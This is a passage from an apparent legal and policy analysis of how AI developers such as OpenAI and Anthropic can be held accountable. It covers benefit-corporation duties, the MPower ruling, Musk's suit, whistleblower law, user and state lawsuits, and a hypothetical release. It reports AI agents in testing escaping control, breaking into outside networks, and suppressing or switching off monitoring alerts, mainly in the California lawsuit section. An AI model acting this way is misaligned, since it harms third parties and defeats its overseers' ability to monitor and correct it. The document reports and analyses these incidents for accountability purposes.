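Users, safety staff and the public cannot sue under section 367. A safety researcher with $2 million of Anthropic stock could sue, but only as an investor. The Long-Term Benefit Trust apparently could not, because its single share is a tiny fraction of the total. It would have to use its power over board seats instead. The OpenAI Foundation owns far more than 2% of OpenAI, but it has little reason to sue directors it can remove.

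### What the safe harbor protects

Section 365(b), which denies affected people any duty owed to them personally, also protects directors from stockholders. A balancing decision satisfies the directors' fiduciary duties if it meets three conditions:

- the directors informed themselves;
- they had no personal interest in the outcome;
- the decision was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

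Section 365(c) limits directors' personal liability for failing to meet the balancing duty. Delaware lets a company's certificate protect its directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. If the directors had no conflict of interest, section 365(c) treats a failure to balance as neither disloyalty nor bad faith for this purpose, unless the certificate says otherwise. A company could therefore use its certificate to expose directors to damages for breaching the balancing duty.

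Under section 365(c), owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict of interest unless it would also create one at an ordinary company. Anthropic's founders therefore do not lose the safe harbor just because they own billions of dollars' worth of shares. But the exception covers only stock in the company itself, so it would not help an OpenAI director who voted on a contract with a supplier in which the director had invested.

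No court has decided whether the safe harbor covers decisions made under OpenAI's mission-only rule. The safe harbor covers decisions that balance the three interests, but OpenAI's directors are not supposed to balance them on safety and security issues. A stockholder could argue that decisions on those issues fall outside the safe harbor, and perhaps outside the ownership threshold too. But few investors would pay for a lawsuit to stop directors from considering investors' returns.

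### The rescue of MPower

The first written decision on these protections came in July 2026 and concerned MPower Financing, a Delaware public benefit corporation that lends to international students who want to study in the United States. In late 2024 the company seemed to be approaching profitability, but its lenders required it to hold at least $17 million in cash by 31 January 2025. It hired an investment bank to raise up to $100 million by selling shares at more than $20 each, but the attempt failed.

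On 20 January, two investment funds, Tilden Park and King Street, offered MPower $15 million. They already held nearly $109 million of its debt and 25.5% of its stock, and Tilden Park had chosen two of MPower's directors. On 30 January, the day before the deadline, they raised the offer to $20 million but asked for the right to convert their existing debt into stock at $2.04 a share. Negotiation later raised the price to $2.25. Investors had paid $15.50 a share in MPower's last funding round, in July 2021.

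Converting the debt would raise the funds' stake in the company from about 25% to nearly 85%. A shareholder who owned 10% beforehand would be left with about 2%.

The board provisionally accepted the terms without the votes of Tilden Park's two directors and appointed a committee of three independent directors to examine the deal. One of the three, Phillip Riese, had already said that stockholders should vote on any deal that diluted them so heavily. The company's lawyer and chief executive also favoured a vote, but one of Tilden Park's directors objected.

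The committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, Gordian, and told Gordian to look for the same amount of money on less costly terms. The committee opened MPower's books to other investors on 6 March and asked for offers by 15 March. Gordian turned away a group of existing stockholders who offered to raise $20 million. Stockholders with more than half the shares wrote to demand a vote but never got one. The committee approved the deal on 28 March. The final agreements provided for a loan of about $28 million. They also gave the funds seven board seats and a veto over new shares, new debt, mergers, and the hiring and firing of managers.

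Stockholders who owned nearly 30% of the company sued the three committee members for breach of fiduciary duty and sued the funds for helping them commit it.

### No duty to get the highest price

At an ordinary Delaware company, the stockholders would have relied on *Revlon*, a 1986 case. The lawyers Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that *Revlon* requires directors who sell control of a company to seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders. Courts also apply enhanced scrutiny, which means they look more closely than usual at how the directors ran the sale and ask whether they acted reasonably.

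In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026), Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook separated the duty to seek the highest price from enhanced scrutiny. Directors of a public benefit corporation do not have to seek the highest price, because a duty to pursue price alone would contradict their duty to balance three interests. But a court might still apply a modified form of enhanced scrutiny and ask whether the directors' balancing fell outside the range of reasonableness. Cook called this "PBC" enhanced scrutiny and left open whether it applies, because the safe harbor had already decided the case.

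The stockholders had conceded that the committee was independent and that they had no evidence of gross negligence, which in Delaware company law means something close to recklessness. Cook did not settle whether directors must only avoid gross negligence when informing themselves or must meet a stricter test of reasonableness, because the stockholders failed under either standard. Cook read the last condition of the safe harbor as a ban on waste, meaning a deal in which the company gets essentially nothing for what it gives. The deal was not waste because MPower had received money it badly needed.

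Cook permanently dismissed the claims against both the directors and the funds. The funds could not be liable for aiding a breach that the law deems not to have happened. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* highlights this wider protection, which other Delaware safe harbors do not always give. At an AI developer, the same protection could cover a large investor or computing partner that had pressed the board for a hasty release.

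Suppose two bidders want to buy an AI developer. One offers $100 a share and plans to dismiss the safety team, while the other offers $90 and would keep it. An ordinary corporation's board that had decided to sell would generally have to take the $100. A public benefit corporation's board can take the $90, but it could also use the mission as an excuse to choose a bidder who had promised to keep the current managers. The main protection against that is the requirement that directors be disinterested.

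The public benefit form may not have changed the result for MPower's directors. Cook wrote that the claims would almost certainly have failed anyway under a separate safe harbor for deals approved by independent directors, and under a clause in MPower's certificate that shields directors from damages. The law firm Richards, Layton & Finger, in *Court of Chancery Holds “Revlon Duties” Inapplicable to Directors of PBCs* (2026), inferred that an ordinary company's directors would probably have won too. The ruling also comes from one trial judge, who decided a motion to dismiss before hearing any evidence.

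### What a plaintiff now has to allege

MPower's stockholders complained that Gordian had not searched widely enough for a better deal, which concerned only their own financial interests. They did not allege that the committee had failed to find out how the deal would affect students or the company's mission. When they later argued that the committee had done no balancing, Cook replied that they had raised the point too late and had no facts to support it. They had never used their right to inspect MPower's records.

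| Safe harbor condition | What MPower's stockholders did | What a later plaintiff needs |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | Criticised only the search for a better price | Facts about what the directors failed to learn on investors, affected people and the public benefit |
| Disinterested | Conceded it | Facts showing a personal stake or a compromising tie |
| Not waste | Did not argue it | Facts showing that the company got essentially nothing in return |

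It is unclear how much a plaintiff must plead under the first row. Cook wrote that a plaintiff must plead facts suggesting that the directors did not reasonably inform themselves "as to the three interests". The more sensible reading is that a plaintiff must address all three interests and show that the directors' information, taken as a whole, was inadequate. A strict reading would require a failure on each interest, so a board that studied its investors' returns in detail but never asked about the public would be safe. That would be strange, because the law requires directors to consider the public. A careful lawyer will plead failures on all three until another judge clarifies the point.

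On either reading, an investor with a financial complaint now has to investigate how the board treated everyone else. The investor's lawsuit may therefore sometimes help the public, but the investor can still settle the case if offered enough money.

The second condition looks more promising for OpenAI's stockholders than it was for MPower's. Many of OpenAI's directors do business with the company, so its stockholders would have no reason to concede that the directors were disinterested. But the stockholders would have to connect a particular tie to a particular decision. Cook noted that a director is not conflicted merely because an interested party chose them, so showing that Anthropic's founders had chosen a director would not be enough.

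### An AI release, with and without a record

Suppose the company behind the fictional Model M is a listed public benefit corporation. Three months after the limited release, its board removes the rule limiting each customer to one agent at a time. Groups of agents break into a hospital's network, and the share price falls by a fifth. An investor with $5 million of stock inspects the board's papers and then sues.

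In one version of events, the directors had read the results of new tests of many agents working together, a sales forecast, customers' requests and the written objections of two safety reviewers. The minutes show that they questioned the outside evaluator and postponed the change by three weeks for another test. The investor will almost certainly lose, even though the reviewers turned out to be right, because the directors knew about all three interests and the company got something in return for the risk it took. The court will not ask whether the directors gave the hospital's safety enough weight.

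In the other version, the directors had seen only a sales forecast and the date of a rival's launch. Nobody had told them about the reviewers' earlier dissent, and they had not asked. The investor can now point out that the papers contained nothing on the risk to outsiders or on whether the change served the mission, and that the forecast left out what a break-in would cost the company. These omissions might be enough to get the case past a motion to dismiss, particularly if the court applies a reasonableness test. The investor's lawyers could then question the directors under oath and demand internal messages.

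Even if the investor won, the case might achieve little. If the certificate has the usual clause protecting directors, those without a conflict would pay no damages. A court could order the company to restore the limit, but this would help only while the model is still running. MPower's stockholders asked the court to expedite their case, but it refused and ruled almost a year after they sued. An AI developer may replace a model several times in that time. The hospital would get nothing from the investor's case and would have to sue under other laws.

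The second board would probably also have won if the investor had sued without first inspecting the papers. The law firm Cooley points out that MPower won because the stockholders never properly alleged a failure to balance, and that the record did not show that any balancing took place. Cook did not say what a court should conclude if a stockholder obtains the minutes and they don't mention the public. If that omission proves nothing, a careless board is better off writing less down.

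### Musk's case against OpenAI

Elon Musk tried to hold OpenAI to its mission under charity law, which did not require him to own shares. He helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). He said he gave the money on condition that OpenAI be open source and remain a nonprofit, as Bloomberg Government reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

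By the trial in April 2026, Musk's allegations had narrowed to two claims, according to Fortune (2026). He alleged that OpenAI had misused money given for a charitable purpose (breach of charitable trust) and that the defendants had kept gains that were not fairly theirs (unjust enrichment). He also accused Microsoft of helping with the breach. He wanted the court to remove Altman as chief executive, among other changes.

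State attorneys general normally enforce a charity's duties. According to MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026), Musk relied on a law that he said also lets donors sue if the charity asked for their gift. OpenAI (2025) replied that Musk had no right to bring the claim and that there was no charitable trust to enforce.

Musk had already tried to stop OpenAI's restructuring. In November 2024 he asked the federal court in California to block an early version of the plan, arguing in part that the two attorneys general had not approved it, according to a later filing by OpenAI (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused. She thought it "a toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, but she offered an early trial because of the public interest. The trial began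 about six months after OpenAI completed the restructuring.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reported that the time limit was three years. The jury found that any harm to Musk came before the cut-off dates, which ranged from August 2021 to August 2022 depending on the claim. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it (Michigan Public, 2026).

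The jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). They therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had held Musk's money in trust, whether it had abandoned its founding mission, or whether its leaders had enriched themselves improperly. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that they also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped, or whether Musk's own attempts to hire away OpenAI's staff should have counted against him. Musk's claims did not concern the balancing duty, so the result does not show how a court would apply it to OpenAI.

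Musk promised to appeal. He first needed a separate final judgment on the two claims, because his antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending. By mid-August the judge had not granted one and Musk had not filed an appeal, according to an account on the legal site Mondaq. The judge had also appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute. Reports that summer of a Musk appeal against OpenAI concerned a different case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

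The time limit would be a problem even for a plaintiff better suited than Musk to represent the public. OpenAI's lawyer called his suit an attempt to sabotage a competitor, and Musk had once proposed taking control of OpenAI himself. A nonprofit can drift from its mission through a series of small decisions, none of which seems worth a lawsuit when it is made. By the time the pattern is obvious, it may be too late to challenge the earliest ones. There are good reasons for time limits, since memories fade and a company cannot plan if anyone may reopen its old decisions. But they mean that someone who wants to enforce a mission in court has to challenge the first clear departure from it.

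The trial did make OpenAI's leaders testify under oath. The public also learned at the trial that the Safety and Security Committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. OpenAI had not been required to announce those requests.

### Better decisions or better paperwork

Directors of public benefit corporations worked under the balancing duty for 13 years before a court issued a written decision on it, so they had little reason to worry about being sued. Nearly two dozen of these companies now trade on public markets or plan to soon, according to the law firm Weil. Private ones are hard to count because the Grunin Center for Law and Social Entrepreneurship could find no comprehensive public list for Delaware.

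MPower's case offers some evidence for each view of what process review achieves. The lenders' directors stayed out of the vote, the committee got independent advice, and the conversion price rose by about 10%. Without the prospect of a lawsuit, the board might have skipped some of this. But other investors had nine days to make an offer, and the owners of most of the stock asked for a vote but did not get one. The final deal also still entitled the lenders to about 85% of the company, roughly the share they had asked for on 30 January.

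Law firms responded to the ruling with advice about records. Cooley told boards to make sure that minutes, resolutions and advisers' instructions show directors weighing all three interests. Wachtell Lipton (2026) wrote that the form is "not a free pass" and that decisions should include a clear record of the interests considered. Sidley warned boards not to abandon careful process. A board could follow most of this advice by adding a paragraph to its minutes, without changing how it makes decisions.

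An AI developer's board, though, will find it hard to produce a convincing record without involving people who know about the risks. If the minutes have to show what the directors knew about the danger to the public, someone must ask the safety staff. Directors will find it harder to approve a release once they have read that the model attacks other people's computers. Informing directors in this way is probably the safe harbor's most useful effect, and it works best on boards that are careless or badly informed. It does little to restrain directors who have made up their minds, since they can read the warning, record that they considered it and go ahead.

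A stockholder or attorney general who obtains several years of board papers can look for signs of whether the board really considers the public or only records that it does. The strongest sign of real consideration would be decisions that changed after the directors learned something, such as a release they postponed or a test they asked the staff to repeat. A board that records careful thought about the public before every launch but has never altered one is probably only creating a record.

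## What safety staff, users and the public can do themselves

Safety staff, users and the public cannot sue over the balancing duty unless they own enough stock. They have to rely on laws against narrower wrongs, such as punishing an employee for reporting a danger, selling a defective product or misleading customers. Most of these laws apply to any company, whether or not it has promised to benefit humanity.

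### What staff can report, and to whom

In 2024 an OpenAI employee could lose a large sum of money by warning the public. The company asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused and put nearly $2 million at risk, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law had given Kokotajlo little protection.

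In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because they protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were still legal. The signatories asked developers to set up anonymous channels for raising concerns, and not to punish staff who went public after those channels failed.

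California dealt with part of this complaint in SB 53. Since January 2026, large developers have had to give safety staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic risks or breaches of the law, and send each person who reports a monthly update (California Labor Code, reproduced by FindLaw). Officers and directors must receive a summary every quarter (Greenberg Traurig, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, 2025). The summary does not go to an officer or director whom the report accuses (Tech Policy Press, *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*).

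This channel could be especially useful at OpenAI, because Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, must receive any safety information sent to the PBC's directors. A worried tester could get a warning to him without relying on a manager to pass it on. But the warning might arrive too late. It could wait up to three months for a quarterly summary, and OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to their tests less than three weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

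SB 53 also forbids retaliation, but how much it protects someone depends on their job. Any employee can report a breach of SB 53, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Only staff who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents can also report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. Who belongs to this second group is unclear, so an engineer who maintains the computers on which a safety team runs its tests might have to hire a lawyer to find out whether they do. Contractors have no protection because legislators removed them from the bill, according to the California State Assembly.

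An employee who suffers retaliation has to sue. Once the employee shows that their report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The California Legislature's *SB 53* also lets the court make the developer pay a successful employee's legal fees.

The law protects reports to managers, the attorney general and federal authorities, but not to journalists. It forbids agreements that prevent protected reports, so a developer could no longer use an exit agreement to stop its safety staff from reporting to the state. A promise never to criticise the company in public might still be valid. The signatories of the 2024 letter got their anonymous channel, but not the right to go public if it fails.

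Another gap became clear in January 2026, when OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said that the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case. SB 53's rule on proof would have helped, but her concerns probably fell short of the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk. In that case, she would have had to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking.

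No federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. The Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover current staff, former employees and contractors. It would protect people who report a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger, even if the danger is legal. Grassley tried to fast-track the bill in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Anthropic's staff gained a more limited protection when the company listed its shares, because federal law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud. This would cover a report that Anthropic misled investors about safety, but not a report that it took a risk staff thought was foolish.

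Since August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors and, in some circumstances, people who go to the press. It also requires an employer to prove that a punishment was unrelated to the report. But it covers only reports of lawbreaking, and most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety staff work in California.

A legal right to report is useful only if the people who receive the reports can also understand them. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* notes that the California attorney general's office may have to judge whether a model really could help someone build a biological weapon. The office has said it is hiring an AI expert, but one expert will have a lot of work.

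### Shares and resignations

Even an employee with perfect legal protection may have a financial reason to keep quiet. Suppose an Anthropic researcher owns 50,000 shares, worth $4.15 million at the offer price, and knows about a danger that would cut the share price by 10% if it became public. Reporting it to the state could eventually cost the researcher $415,000, and no whistleblower law would repay that. Selling the shares first could be insider trading. The better the company does, the more the shares are worth and the more the researcher could lose by reporting the danger.

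OpenAI's staff have less freedom to sell their shares because the company isn't listed. It filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, according to *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026). Staff who expect to become rich when the company lists have a reason to wait until afterwards to voice their doubts.

Shares can also make staff more willing to speak out. A researcher who has already sold a few million dollars' worth can afford to resign, but a junior colleague with a mortgage may not be able to. The people most able to speak freely may therefore be those who joined early and have already left, and their knowledge quickly goes out of date.

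Staff do not need a statute to resign in public. In September 2026 a researcher left Anthropic with a warning that AI threatened humanity's existence, and the resignation went viral. Dario Amodei then published an essay asking the industry to slow down, and OpenAI joined Anthropic in pledging to do so, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The resignation may not have caused either decision, since companies were also disclosing new break-ins by their agents that month. A researcher who resigns also loses access to new test results and can describe only earlier ones, or perhaps not even those if they signed a confidentiality agreement.

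### What users can claim

Every user has a contract with the developer, on standard terms that the developer wrote. These terms usually limit what the company has to pay and often require disputes to go to private arbitration, so a contract claim is better suited to a billing error than to a serious injury.

Users can also sue over what a company told them. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users proposed a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of many people with the same complaint. They say that staff at outside companies review millions of conversations and that OpenAI therefore misled them about privacy, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

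Families have brought the gravest claims, under product liability law. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. They say ChatGPT made their son psychologically dependent on it and encouraged his suicide (Hendrix, 2025, *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*). Their amended complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, includes claims of negligence and of strict liability, which can make a company owe compensation for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The defendants also include employees and investors whom the parents could not yet name.

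Users have an advantage over stockholders because they already hold some of the evidence. Adam's parents had his conversations. They allege in their complaint that OpenAI's own systems had flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The parents can use these figures to argue that the company had enough information to intervene. They still have to prove that a defect in the product caused his death, and OpenAI can dispute whether a chatbot's words are a product.

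Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025 on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The lawsuits allege that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model too early despite internal warnings that it was manipulative and too eager to please, according to The Independent's *OpenAI faces 7 lawsuits claiming ChatGPT drove people to suicide, delusions*. To prove this, the plaintiffs will need records that safety staff wrote before the release. A reviewer who is overruled may gain little from objecting at the time, but the objection could later help a user win in court.

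In February 2026 a court order brought together cases from Los Angeles and San Francisco as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) in San Francisco Superior Court. More cases followed, including *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026), a wrongful-death complaint from June. It also names the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant, so the nonprofit may have to answer for harm by the company it oversees.

### States and the Federal Trade Commission

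Governments can bring consumer protection cases without waiting for an injured user to sue. On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. In its press release, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), the attorney general's office accused the company of hiding serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation and has sued Sam Altman personally.

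Eleven days later, 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for documents. According to Lyn, it covered topics including user engagement, health data, minors and the models' tendency to flatter people. By November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to children and dangerous advice to adults, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

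The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating AI companies. Keith (2026) wrote in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the agency had not said whether it had found a violation. On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. It wants documents on safety incidents and safeguards, and on marketing and privacy policies, which lets it compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. The agency also plans to question senior executives under oath, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

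Users cannot decide what the FTC or a state investigates, and either can settle a case without asking them. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable when the agents they test hack other people's systems. But he also sits on a White House task force that seems more interested in American leadership in AI than in regulation, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

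### Whether users get a formal say

All of these cases come after the harm. None of the leading developers appears to let users vote for directors or appeal to an independent body against a decision to release or withdraw a model. Some have asked the public for advice. In 2023 Anthropic invited about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a model. This was consultation in Bovens's sense, and the participants could not penalise Anthropic for ignoring them.

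Meta gives users of its social networks something closer to a formal say. Its Oversight Board, which began taking cases in 2020, hears appeals from users over posts that Meta has removed or left up. Meta has promised to obey the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta must respond to but may reject. Meta pays for the board through a trust, so it can't easily cut off the money after an unwelcome ruling.

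Meta's Oversight Board hears only a tiny share of the appeals it receives, and it does not decide whether Meta may launch a product. An AI developer could set up a similar board for disputes about closed accounts or a model's refusal to discuss a subject. This would be harder to do for model releases, because a release affects every user at once and many people who aren't users.

Users also want different things. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, so many customers complained that the company restored it for paying users within days. That same month, the Raine family sued OpenAI over GPT-4o. A board elected by users might well have voted to bring the model back.

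### California's case for the public

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The filing names both the OpenAI Foundation and the PBC, and makes two claims. It is 31 pages long, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state says OpenAI told the public that it tested experimental models under strict controls and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that the agents got into other organisations' systems without permission. One example it gives is access to non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, according to IBTimes UK. The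 complaint also cites OpenAI's admission in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, the Associated Press reported.

The second claim is public nuisance, an old legal doctrine against conduct that endangers or obstructs a whole community, such as blocking a road or polluting a river. California argues that unsafe testing of powerful models does this, and that the possible harm outweighs the testing's social value. Californian cities and counties won a nuisance case against former makers of lead paint, but Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to apply nuisance law to a maker of opioid drugs. It is uncertain how a court would apply it to software that breaks into computers.

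Bonta's figure of 80 incidents comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. Some of the incidents may have been trivial. But the figure is higher than what OpenAI has told the public or outside researchers have found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Bonta's office therefore used subpoenas and an investigation to get a number that voluntary incident reports had not provided.

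California's complaint says OpenAI responded to the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages, according to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), which cites the news site CyberScoop. Now that the state has sued, a judge can order the company to answer. The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. Bonta's office says the known attacks may be "just the tip of the iceberg", the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported.

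California wants court orders to stop the practices, the return of money or property that OpenAI acquired through them, and the surrender of any profits. Profits would be hard to calculate, since at least one of the models in the attack was unreleased and had no customers. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, civil penalties of $2,500 per violation would total $400,000. But courts have sometimes counted misleading statements by the number of people they reached, and on that basis a million misled customers would mean penalties of $2.5 billion per defendant.

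OpenAI denies that it has been secretive. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that since July it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, including a technical report and a separate independent one. He said it had also told the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI's complaint about being singled out is partly fair, given the break-ins at Anthropic and Meta. That may be a good argument for suing those companies too, but it doesn't rebut the claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own testing.

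Neither claim is under SB 53 or the restructuring agreements, though the state could use both. The Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff sue over breaches of other laws as "unlawful" practices, so California might still use SB 53 in the case. The memorandum that Bonta signed in 2025 requires OpenAI to give his office timely information about its operations. If OpenAI did stonewall him, it may also have broken that promise.

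Bonta had good reasons to choose the older laws. To show a breach of the mission-only rule, the state would need to prove what OpenAI's directors were thinking about. Under the older laws, it can compare a public statement about testing with what happened in the tests. A claim under the memorandum would also draw attention to Bonta's own decision to accept the restructuring. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups had already asked him to revisit that decision, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

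When the state sued, no court had tested the allegations, and Bonta's office was still asking anyone with relevant information to come forward. That gave OpenAI's safety staff another place to take their evidence.

### Who else can act for the public

Private groups have filed similar suits. On 29 September, seven weeks before California sued, a public interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). In November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX to make them pause development (Sostav, 2026, *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*).

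Unlike Bonta, members of these groups can sue under California's Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. To sue for public nuisance, they must usually have suffered a special injury of their own. Hugging Face could probably meet both requirements, but someone who only fears the next attack could not. People at risk of a disaster therefore depend on an official to sue before it happens.

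A product can also harm people who never used it. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT, AFP reported. In April 2026, Florida opened a criminal investigation into the chatbot's role in a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University.

Voters choose the attorney general in most American states, including California and Delaware, so the public has some indirect control over these cases. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won new attorney general offices in five states that month, including Texas and Ohio, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. But an election is an imprecise way to object to one company's testing, and a new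 attorney general can drop a predecessor's case.

### Narrow duties compared with the balancing duty

A plaintiff can usually prove a breach of one of these narrower duties without deciding how much weight each constituency deserves.

| Claim | What the plaintiff has to show | What the claim leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation under SB 53 | A protected report contributed to the punishment | Whether the company fixed the danger |
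| Product liability | A defect in the product caused the injury | Harm from models that were never on sale |
| Unfair competition | The company misled people, broke another law or acted unfairly | Whether the company shares AI's benefits widely |
| Public nuisance | The conduct unreasonably endangered or obstructed the community | Harm to one user in private |
| Balancing duty | The directors were uninformed or had a conflict of interest, or no sensible person would have approved | Little in principle, but courts rarely review the result |

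Public nuisance is the partial exception, because a court deciding whether conduct was unreasonable can weigh its harm against its value to society and does not have to defer to the directors, as Delaware's safe harbor requires. If California's claim reaches trial, a San Francisco court may therefore come closer to judging OpenAI's balance of interests than a Delaware court would. The San Francisco court would still consider only the testing, not what the models might do for medicine or how much the delay would cost investors.

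The narrow duties can also conflict. The users in the privacy case object that strangers read their conversations. The Raines object that OpenAI's systems flagged alarming messages and the company did too little about them, and British Columbia thinks it should have reported a user's activity. OpenAI could satisfy the first group by reading fewer conversations and the others by reading more. Each court will consider only its own case, so the company will have to find a policy that all of them can accept.

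## Whether these arrangements change costly decisions

A lawsuit or a subpoena can make any developer more careful, whether or not it has promised to benefit humanity. OpenAI and Anthropic also have mission guardians, bodies that hold power over a company's board in order to protect its mission. To find out whether such a structure adds anything, it makes sense to look at decisions that hurt the company, since managers need no guardian to make a safe choice that also pays. A decision is evidence for the structure only if:

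- it cost the company something, such as money, staff or customers;
- the people to whom the structure gives power made the decision or forced it;
- a similar company without the structure would have acted differently.

The comparison with a similar company is the hardest part, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. The test is also so strict that it misses cases where managers quietly drop a risky plan because they expect a guardian to object. This may have happened at OpenAI, where Zico Kolter testified that his committee's questions had caused delays. Passing the test also doesn't show that a decision was wise.

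| Decision | Costly? | Made by the structure's holders? | Different without the structure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman, November 2023 | Yes, it nearly lost its staff | Yes | Probably |
| Ben & Jerry's independent board ends its Israeli licence, July 2021 | Yes, though by how much is disputed | Yes | Yes, since its owner objected |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, February 2026 | Yes | Apparently not | Unclear |
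| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models, September 2026 | Yes, by an unknown amount | Unknown | Unclear |

Mission guardians clearly made the first two decisions, and both were reversed. The other two lasted at least as long as the companies intended, but there is no public evidence that a guardian was responsible for them.

### Five days without Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said the board had wanted to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. The directors owed no duty to investors, so they did not need the agreement of Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion.

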